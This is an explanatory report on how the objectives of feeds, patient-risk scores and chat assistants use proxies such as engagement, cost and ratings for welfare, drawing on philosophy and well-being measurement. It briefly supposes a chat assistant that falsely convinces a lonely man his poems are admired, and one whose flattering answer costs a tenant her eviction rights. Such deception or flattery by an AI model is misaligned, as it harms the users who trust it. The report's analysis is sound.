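# How well the objectives of automated decision systems capture long-term welfare and felt satisfaction

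## What automated decision systems optimise

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends choices about people without a person weighing each case. Such systems choose which posts appear at the top of a social media feed, which patients get a call about extra care and which borrowers get a loan. Chat programs that answer questions about a rash or a tenancy agreement also count, since they choose what to tell each person. Designers have to express how good a choice is as a number, called the objective function, and they build the system to make that number as large or as small as possible. The number might be clicks or the error in a forecast of medical costs.

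Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, though theories differ on what it consists of. Felt satisfaction is a person's own sense of being pleased with an outcome or with life, either at the moment or looking back. The records that a system produces in ordinary use contain neither, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Whether the resulting decisions are good for people depends on how closely the proxy follows what it replaces, and on whether it continues to do so once the system acts to increase it.

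Three systems will serve as running examples. A social feed ranks posts for each user, and its objective function adds up predictions of what the user will do with them. A patient score helps a hospital or insurer fill limited places on an extra-care programme. Software predicts from past records what each patient will cost in the coming year, and staff offer places to those with the highest predictions, using cost as a proxy for need. For a chat assistant, developers ask people to rate or compare answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well with the second model, using the ratings as a proxy for helpfulness.

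The feed and the assistant are optimised to increase their proxies, whereas the patient score is trained to minimise the error in predicting its proxy, cost. A model that predicted cost perfectly would fully meet this objective, but the programme could still enrol the wrong patients.

### From predictions to a ranking

Social feeds are the easiest of the three to inspect, because X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its ranking code. Engagement is an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply or time spent watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a day-long workshop of academics and staff from seven platforms, reports that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*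 (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. It describes this kind of ranking as optimising for revealed preference, meaning what a person's behaviour suggests they want.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens when a user opens the main timeline, based on the code that X released in 2025. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Models then predict how the user would respond to each one. Filters before and after that step remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user, and a last stage adds advertisements.

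The objective function enters where the predictions become a score. In its basic form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight the designers give that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

In an invented feed with two actions, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. For one user, the models predict a 0.05 chance of a like for post A and 0.10 for post B, and a 0.04 chance of a reply for A and 0.005 for B.

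- Post A: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.04) = 0.45
- Post B: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.005) = 0.15

Post A scores three times as high as post B, although the user is twice as likely to like B. Almost nine-tenths of A's score comes from the reply term. A ranks first whenever a reply has more than about 1.4 times the weight of a like.

The sum doesn't depend on why people reply, so A still scores 0.45 if it draws replies because it infuriates its readers. There is some evidence that this happens on X. *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, a 404 Media article, describes a study in which replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. But Epstein, whom the article quotes, singled out replying as the action in which people's values were meaningfully out of line with those of the post.

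The invented weights are close to real ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) runs a simulation with Twitter's published 2023 weights, which were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. With those weights, post A would score nearly five times as high as post B. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Business Insider analysis of X's weights as of August 2026. A reply counted for about 5 and a like for 0.5, the same ratio as in the example, while copying a post's link to share it counted for about 20.

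Such weights multiply predicted probabilities, and some actions are much rarer than others, so the weights alone don't show how much the company values each action. If a typical user likes one post in 20 and replies to one in 200, a reply needs ten times the weight of a like to have the same influence on the average score. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, gives this adjustment for rarity as one stated reason for the large weights.

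Designers can also give an action a negative weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a user pressing "not interested in this tweet". Suppose the invented feed gives that button a weight of −50, and the user would press it with probability 0.01 on post A and 0.001 on post B. A's score drops to −0.05 and B's to 0.10, so B now comes first. This helps only to the extent that annoyed readers press the button, and few do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis which found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

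Real formulas are longer than this one, often with hundreds more terms and adjustments. The published figures are snapshots because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed, platforms change their weights frequently. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code relied on a model, service, list or setting that the release did not contain. The code does show a discount on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, with a default of 0.75, but X may use a different value. The August 2026 release did include the weights, but X withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

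### Four levels at which a metric can be an objective

People often say that a platform "maximises engagement", which can refer to its ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can treat a metric as its objective, and the claim may be true at one level and false at another.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics | What "maximises engagement" would mean |
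|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole company is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts | Executives set a target for total engagement |
| Holdout comparison | Whether six to twelve months of a team's work had an effect | Change in impressions, daily active users or quality | The team has to show more engagement than in a group without its new features |
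| Launch test | Whether to release a feature, after one to two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality | A feature goes out if it raises engagement during the test |
| Ranking formula | Which post a user sees first | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Posts with the highest predicted engagement come first |

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps on the old version of a system to measure the effect of changes. An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Quality here means a score for an item that does not depend on the user, such as a rating for spam or clickbait.

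Clicks, the clearest engagement metric in the table, appear only at the two lower levels. The typical metrics at the higher levels include daily active users, which measures retention, meaning whether and how often users come back to a service. In a company with these goals, engagement in the formula is a proxy for retention, and how either relates to the user's welfare is a separate question.

Engagement is a fairly good proxy for retention. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and came back less often. In published experiments from 2020, a similar change cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal feeds' formulas also included quality terms and other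 adjustments, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters.

The levels can also conflict. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking for clicks alone to ranking for clicks and watch time together. Clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run, so a launch test based only on clicks would have led YouTube to reject a change that served its own goal. Facebook gave a random group of users a formula with fewer quality terms. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The first month's results alone would have suggested that the quality terms reduced activity, when in the long run they increased it.

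Companies also have no reliable way to tell which weights in the formula would best serve the top-level goal. Experiments give trustworthy answers but must be large, long and numerous, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Past data are more abundant, but users who reply a lot differ from those who don't in ways that also affect whether they return. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to solve this problem. The weights in a running feed are therefore partly guesswork, even for retaining users.

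The same distinctions apply to the other two systems. A hospital might want fewer emergency admissions and judge its programme by that standard after a year, but choose its software by how well it predicts cost. A chat company might aim for subscriptions, release a new version because testers preferred it, and train the assistant on predicted ratings. A description of such a system's objective therefore needs to specify the level.

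### Why designers use proxies

Even a designer who cared only about users' welfare would need proxies. A feed records clicks, replies and viewing times for nearly everything it shows, within seconds and at almost no cost. Insurers already have cost data because they have to pay bills. A rater can compare two answers from an assistant in a few minutes, but the effect of the advice on the person who took it may not show for months, and usually nobody checks.

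Asking people directly is slower and yields far less data. Platforms run item-level surveys, which ask a user about one specific item, such as whether a post was worth their time. They show these surveys for only a small fraction of impressions, so they have to train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

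Survey questions about the service or about life as a whole have a different problem, because a single change to the ranking barely affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect on broad outcomes such as well-being below 0.05 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people differ on a scale) after one to six months. By the usual statistical conventions, a company would need roughly 6,300 answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01 SD. An internal Facebook document of 2020 described measures of user sentiment as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. Small measured effects do not show that feeds have no effect on welfare, since short experiments on individuals can miss changes that are slow or that spread between people. But an engineer who has two weeks to decide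 whether to release a feature can measure its effect on clicks, and probably cannot detect its effect on well-being with a survey.

Engagement data are plentiful, but a small share of users produces most of the engagement on a typical platform, so the data over-represent the people who click and reply most. People who want a larger audience can also manipulate the counts. A survey sent to a random sample of users is less prone to both problems, even if few people respond.

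A proxy can diverge from welfare in several ways. People's behaviour may not reflect what they want, as when a user replies to a post but wishes never to see another like it. People may also approve of something that doesn't benefit them, as when someone gives a high rating to an assistant's flattering answer and is worse off for having followed it. An objective can also omit goods that contribute to welfare. If a feed's formula has no term for sleep, an hour of lost sleep doesn't lower a post's score.

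The patient score uses cost as its label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, to stand for the concept of need. This can leave a gap between label and concept, since a very ill patient who cannot get to a doctor may cost little. The last gap is between early and late outcomes. Facebook's experiment with the quality terms is an example, even when only the company's own traffic is considered.

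## Welfare, preference and felt satisfaction, and how each is measured

Judging whether a proxy diverges from welfare requires a view of what welfare is. Philosophers more often call it well-being, meaning whatever is good for a person in itself. According to Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), wealth doesn't qualify, because people value it only as a means to something else.

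In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families, and most philosophers still use his division. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The division has been criticized, including in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which proposes a more expansive one. Parfit's three families are enough for this report, because the same feed can succeed under one and fail under another.

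### Pleasure, desire and lists of goods

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. A hedonist designer would want the feed to maximise users' good feelings minus their bad ones over their whole lives, so if a post cost a user an hour of sleep, the next day's tiredness would count against it. The patient score would rank people by how much suffering a place on the programme would spare them.

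The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give a person the experiences they most enjoyed, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their life, and they would never know that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things as well as to feel that they have done them. A chat assistant could raise the same problem on a small scale if it falsely convinced a lonely man that thousands of strangers admired his poems. If he never found out, a hedonist would have to count his pleasure in full.

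According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the strongest hedonist reply to the experience machine objection is that people get more pleasure from activities such as reading or playing games when they are not trying to maximise pleasure. Hedonism can therefore explain why people come to value these activities for their own sake. The intuition against the machine might then be a useful habit of mind but poor evidence about welfare. This reply weakens the objection but gives no independent reason to accept hedonism.

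Bentham's method of adding up pleasures also has awkward results. Suppose someone could choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, with very faint pleasures, for as long as they liked. By Bentham's method, a long enough oyster life would be better, and enough hours of mild amusement from a feed would outweigh a friendship. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others. But if those pleasures are better because they are nobler, then something besides pleasantness seems to matter.

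Desire theories say that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. Of the three theories, they are the closest to ranking by engagement, because economists found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. The simplest version counts only present desires, which is a problem in the case of a teenager who holds a gun to his head, furious that his mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He wants to pull the trigger, but he would plainly be better off putting the gun down.

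Counting desires over a whole life avoids that problem but creates another. Parfit imagined a free, highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, and severe suffering if the dose doesn't come. Someone who takes it fulfils a strong desire every day, so the addiction counts as a gain under a theory that adds up fulfilled desires. A feed would also score well under this theory if it made people want to check it each morning, even if checking it gave them little pleasure.

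Desire theorists can give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, such as not becoming an addict, but some of those desires may still be ill-informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk rather than work outside as a cook or gardener, because he has no idea what those lives are like. The usual fix is to count only what a person would want if fully informed. The person must also actually have the desire, a condition that designers could easily miss. If a feed shows someone long articles because he would want them if he knew more, but he doesn't want them now, the articles fulfill no desire of his, and anyone who thinks he benefits is relying on an objective list of what is good for people.

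More information doesn't help much with adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A patient who has given up hope of seeing a specialist may know exactly what the specialist could do for her and still sincerely say she doesn't want an appointment. Some adjustment is sensible. A forty-year-old who gives up the dream of playing professional football and takes up coaching may have lost nothing by it. A critic needs a standard other than present wants to distinguish these cases, and usually appeals to goods such as health or freedom.

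Objective list theories start from such goods, typically including friendship and knowledge. A system built on such a theory would promote these goods directly, even for users who preferred something else. This invites the charge of paternalism or élitism, because the designer's idea of a good life would override the user's own. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them. Another is to include autonomy, or running one's own life, on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, so someone can believe that poetry is better for people than cat videos and still oppose all interference. This last reply is less useful to the designer of a feed, who has to choose which post to put first.

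*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) turns the dispute into a fictional meeting at a technology company that needs a single metric. A libertarian proposes engagement, corrected by occasionally asking users whether they are doing what they most want to do. A behavioural scientist wants to minimise the regret users report when they review a timeline of their activities. The company's ethicist objects that people might have regretted the alternative even more, or may feel no regret because they don't know what they missed. She suggests learning from similar users with more life experience, or from experts on what makes a life go well, with users free to choose their own philosophy or religion as a guide. None of the proposals is purely hedonist, since none would measure how people feel from moment to moment.

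### Decision utility and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain that it brings. In its example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is equally likely to use either toaster. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, and an observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the shock didn't matter.

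Clicks and replies are evidence of decision utility. A measure of experienced utility starts from instant utility, how good or bad a person feels at one moment, and adds the moments up. If an episode consists of n equally long moments with ratings u₁ to uₙ, then

total utility = v(u₁) + v(u₂) + … + v(uₙ)

where a neutral feeling counts as zero. The function v converts each rating into a value. It is needed because a pain of 8 may be more or less than twice as bad as a pain of 4, and it must keep the ratings in the same order. In the paper, time is continuous and the sum is an integral.

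Kahneman and colleagues derive this rule from three seemingly modest conditions. Adding a period of neutral feeling to an episode leaves the total unchanged, raising the rating of any moment never lowers the total, and replacing one period with a better one improves the whole, regardless of what comes before or after.

The last condition, which economists call separability, seems to fail for activities. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether someone spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. The reply is that separability applies to feelings, and the tennis player's tiredness will already show in how the walk feels. The ratings then have to capture everything relevant, which is a demanding requirement. *Back to Kahneman* argues that episodes meeting these requirements may be hard to find.

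The rule also ignores order, so a life that starts badly and improves counts the same as one with the same experiences in reverse. Some philosophers reject this, and *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) lists time neutrality and separability among the theory's philosophical problems. But time neutrality has a clear advantage for judging an automated system. When people choose, they tend to give extra weight to whatever comes soonest, which favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms. A total over time gives equal weight to present and future experiences.

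The 1997 paper suggests that a benevolent planner could use total experienced utility as an objective function, but only where someone has already judged that experience is the right criterion. It does not endorse hedonism as a complete theory of welfare.

### What people remember

Platforms can rarely record feelings minute by minute, so they ask people afterwards. The answers measure remembered utility, which can differ from how people felt during the experience. In a range of experiments, people's overall rating of an episode was close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end (the peak-end effect), and the episode's length made little difference (duration neglect).

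Suppose a patient rates pain from 0 to 10 once a minute during two procedures. The longer one causes the same pain as the shorter one, minute for minute, and then adds two minutes of milder pain.

| Procedure | Pain each minute | Total | Average | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 22 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Long | 2, 5, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 28 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The long procedure contains all the pain of the short one and some more, so it is worse in total under any v that counts mild pain as pain. But the peak-end rule predicts that the patient will remember it as better. A rule based on average pain makes the same prediction, because the mild minutes also lower the average.

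In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested the prediction with cold water. Participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 participants chose the longer one. Most correctly identified which trial had lasted longer. People who compare hypothetical descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always pick the short one, so the result depends on judging each episode from memory.

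In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) asked 733 outpatients at a Toronto hospital to take part in a trial between November 1994 and December 1995, and 682 agreed. Near the end of each examination, staff opened a sealed envelope to learn which procedure to follow. They finished as usual for 345 patients. For the other 337, they left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the examination. Patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and didn't know which group they were in.

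As intended, the extension made patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other, and patients later rated the total discomfort at 4.4 and 4.9, all out of 10. The effect on behaviour was weaker. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that chance could easily explain. After adjustment for patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes return rates as significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment.

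The trial also leaves open whether remembered discomfort follows the peak and end of an experience or its average. Patients' ratings of total discomfort correlated at 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with the peak, 0.33 with the final minutes and only 0.10 with duration. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, about as strong as for the simple average. Duration had essentially no effect. Duration neglect therefore seems more dependable than the peak-end rule, and it may matter more for long-term welfare. Someone asked to rate an evening on a social feed may give much the same answer whether it lasted one hour or four.

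Evidence from everyday life is mixed on how much the most intense moments of an experience (its peaks) and its end shape later judgements. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared momentary reports with later judgements in four samples totalling 1,889 people. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence, but its size depended on the wording of the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence from three national samples in which the duration-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they rated a day, and the end of the day had little influence. It also cites a study in which the influence of peaks and ends faded somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. So a satisfaction survey may measure different things depending on when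 the company sends it.

A hedonist can call it a benefit to improve a patient's memory of a procedure by adding pain, if the patient then returns for screening and avoids a cancer. Armitage objects that doctors who prolong a procedure without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy, and that telling the patient might destroy the effect. A company that raised its ratings by arranging for sessions to end well would face the same difficulty.

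### Five ways to put a number on welfare

Researchers have several instruments to choose from, and each fits some theories of welfare better than others.

| Measure | What people report | How it becomes a number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | How they feel when a phone or beeper prompts them | Average over the sampled moments | Many interruptions for each person |
| Day reconstruction | How they felt in each episode of the previous day | Ratings weighted by the length of the episode | Depends on memory of the day |
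| Life-satisfaction scale | How satisfied they are with life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10 | Average over people | Sensitive to the questions that come before it |
| Quality-adjusted life year (QALY) | Their health problems, on a standard questionnaire | Health weight × years | Leaves out most of life beyond health |
| Wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) | Life satisfaction from 0 to 10 | Change in points × years × people | Treats every one-point step as equal |

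Experience sampling comes closest to measuring instant utility, but it requires many reports from each participant. Scharbert and colleagues collected 131,575 across four samples, about 70 per person. Day reconstruction takes less effort. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or lunch, and rate their feelings in each. Researchers can then account for how long each episode lasted, which people tend to neglect when they judge an experience from memory. Both methods measure how people feel, so neither would detect anything wrong with life on Nozick's experience machine.

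People answering a life-satisfaction question judge their lives as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that many psychologists who use such questions assume some form of hedonism. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues instead that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from a kind of desire theory, in which a person's life goes well to the extent that it matches what they want for it overall. The desire reading fits the question better, since people can be satisfied with a life that includes a good deal of stress. It also means that experience sampling and life-satisfaction questions can give different results without either being wrong.

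The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses both subjective and objective measures of well-being. Its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being*, published in 2013 and updated in 2025, distinguish life evaluation, feelings, and eudaimonia, a sense of purpose or of doing something worthwhile. The guidelines recommend a standard 0-to-10 question on life satisfaction for national surveys, and treat subjective measures as a complement to data on health, income and other conditions of life.

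The scales need construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2008), Krueger and Schkade asked a group of women the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and the two sets of answers correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7 for both life satisfaction and day reconstruction. Correlations of this size are adequate for comparing large groups but poor for tracking one person. Context can also distort the answers. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), Angus Deaton found that asking political questions first lowered people's ratings of their lives by far more than the worst of the crisis did. A company that compares two versions of a product should therefore ask both groups the same questions in the same order.

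Health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to compare treatments. Each year of life is multiplied by a weight for the person's state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. The weights usually come from surveys in which members of the public say how they would trade length of life against quality. QALYs therefore measure preferences, which are often not the patient's own.

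The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) advises officials on valuing effects that QALYs and market prices do not capture. It defines one WELLBY as a one-point change in life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. It recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

Suppose the extra-care programme sends a nurse to visit a housebound patient every week for two years. The patient's health weight rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and her life satisfaction from 5 to 6, mostly because she is less lonely.

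- QALYs gained: 0.05 × 2 years = 0.1
- WELLBYs gained: 1 × 2 years = 2
- Value of the WELLBYs: 2 × £13,000 = £26,000

A hospital that counted only QALYs would miss most of what the patient gained.

The same arithmetic makes small effects of large systems look important. If a change to a feed lowered life satisfaction by 0.02 of a point for ten million users over a year, the loss would be 200,000 WELLBYs, or £2.6 billion. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points, the effect is 0.01 SD, which only a very large survey could detect. Such scales are also hard to use as an objective because, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) observe in *Positive AI*, well-being changes slowly while companies optimise their systems in fast cycles.

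### Whether the answers can be averaged

Measuring welfare in WELLBYs means treating a rise in life satisfaction from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 7 to 8, and assuming that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Bond and Lang challenge such assumptions in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). They argue that survey answers rank people but don't establish the distances between points on the scale, and that different distances can reverse a comparison of averages.

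The ranking of two feeds by their users' mean life rating can depend on how much difference in feeling each step of the scale represents. Suppose three users of feed A all rate their lives at 6, while two users of feed B give a 4 and the third gives a 9. A has the higher mean, 6 against about 5.7. But suppose also that the steps near the top stand for larger differences in how people feel, so that a 9 should count as 12 and the lower answers can stay as they are. The same answers then give B the higher mean, about 6.7 against 6.

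Bond and Lang show that the standard statistical models always allow a reversal of this kind when the spread of happiness differs between two groups. They reversed the standard results in each of nine prominent areas of happiness research, using transformations they considered plausible. They also tested whether different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected that hypothesis.

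One response is to compare medians instead of means, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2022) proposes. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, and stretching the scale cannot change who that is. In the example, A's median is 6 and B's is 4, however large the steps near the top of the scale are. The drawback is that the median ignores how badly off the worst-off are, so B's median would not change if one of its users fell from 4 to 0.

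Others defend numerical ratings of feelings because they predict what people do. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Oswald used surveys that had followed people in three countries over several decades. The lower someone rated a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely that person was to leave, and the relationship was nearly linear. If the steps near the top of the rating scale were several times larger than the rest, one might expect a sharp bend there. This evidence is indirect, because the likelihood of leaving need not rise in proportion to unhappiness.

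There is also some evidence that people share a scale for momentary feelings. In an earlier colonoscopy study, which Kahneman and colleagues describe, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later evaluations.

The objection is strongest against comparisons between countries or decades. In a randomised experiment, people who tend to give high scores are split roughly equally between the groups, so individual answering styles matter less. The result can still reverse if answers are more spread out in one group than in the other, or if a product changes how people use the scale. Findings are safest when the share of people at or above every step of the scale moves in the same direction. A difference in means of a few hundredths of a point, with more people at both extremes, is much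 harder to interpret.

### Whether people adapt to bad conditions

Amartya Sen argued that self-reports can also conceal deprivation, because people who have long gone without come to expect little. His example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) was a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A score trained to predict patients' self-rated health would have given those widows low priority for care.

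Adaptation can mean that people's feelings recover after a misfortune, in which case a hedonist should conclude that they are less badly off than outsiders suppose. It can also mean that they feel as bad as before but give a higher number because they have lowered their standards, which would be a fault in the scale. The two can't be told apart from a single answer, though repeated reports of particular feelings or symptoms may help.

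People also adapt less completely than is often claimed. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), the 29 paralysed accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5, against 3.82 in the comparison group, yet the study is often cited as proof that paralysed people end up as happy as anyone else. Surveys that question the same people before and after the event provide better evidence. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) followed Germans and Britons who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years.

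So life-satisfaction scales do detect many bad conditions, including lasting ones. Lucas's results do not refute Sen's point, however, because they concern people who had lost something, and the widows may never have had good health care to compare with. For people in that position, a designer needs information that doesn't depend on their expectations, such as their blood pressure or whether they can walk to a clinic.

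A person can therefore feel satisfied while badly off, or dissatisfied while well off. In the cases below, "well off" and "badly off" describe whether a person has goods that nearly every theory of welfare gives some reason to count, such as health and a secure home, and how the decision affected those goods.

| | Well off | Badly off |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | A patient gets a place on the extra-care programme, spends less time in hospital and is glad of the nurse's visits. | A tenant gives a chat assistant top marks for a reassuring answer, and doesn't yet know that following it has cost her the right to challenge an eviction. |
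| **Dissatisfied** | A patient remembers a colonoscopy as the worst hour of his year. The doctor found and removed a growth that would have become cancer. | A very ill man has low recorded costs because he can't get to a doctor. The patient score ranks him low, he gets no extra care, and he is angry about it. |

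## Why people's behaviour can misstate what they want

Companies that rank by engagement can defend the practice with an argument from revealed preference. Applied to a feed, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose what they want. If a user watches another video, she prefers it to anything else she could do with the time.
2. Longer use shows more wanting. A user who stays for ten videos gets more out of the visit than she would from a visit of five.
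3. So a company that makes visits as long as possible serves its users as well as it can.

The argument often works. If a man orders the same curry every Friday, a company can tell that he likes it without surveying him, and a company that infers preferences from behaviour doesn't have to decide for its users what is worth watching. The argument assumes that people are better off when they get what they want, which desire theorists accept and hedonists don't. But it can fail even if desire theorists are right, because both of its premises are doubtful.

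*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with inferring what people want from what they do. It describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would have been more likely to be what the guest wanted. The host means well in either case, and the paper likewise assumes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but misreads their behaviour.

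### A model with two selves

In the model, a user sees a stream of items one at a time, and two selves share control of when she stops. While the reflective self is still interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. By viewing an item, the user gives up W, the value she would have gained by spending that time elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content.

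A visit then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. Each item has a chance of 1 − q of being the last one it wants, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, as it takes six rolls on average to get a particular number on a die. Each item brings a net gain of v − W, so the phase's expected gain is (v − W)/(1 − q).

In the second phase the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The last item of the first phase may already fail, in which case she leaves at once. On average she sees p/(1 − p) further items. They are worth nothing to the reflective self and each costs W, so the expected loss is pW/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives

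expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it can foresee how visits turn out on average. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and that the company tries out more and more moreish content.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
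|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

As the content's moreishness, p, rises, sessions double in length to 10 while the user's utility falls to zero. If p rises any further, she quits and session length drops to 0. To the company, one of its most engaged users would seem to have deleted her account for no reason. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

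Assuming that users have foresight favours the platform, because it means that no user is worse off on average for having the app. A user who misjudged p could be worse off. If she thought it was 0.8 when it was really 0.9, she would expect a utility of 1 and get −4.

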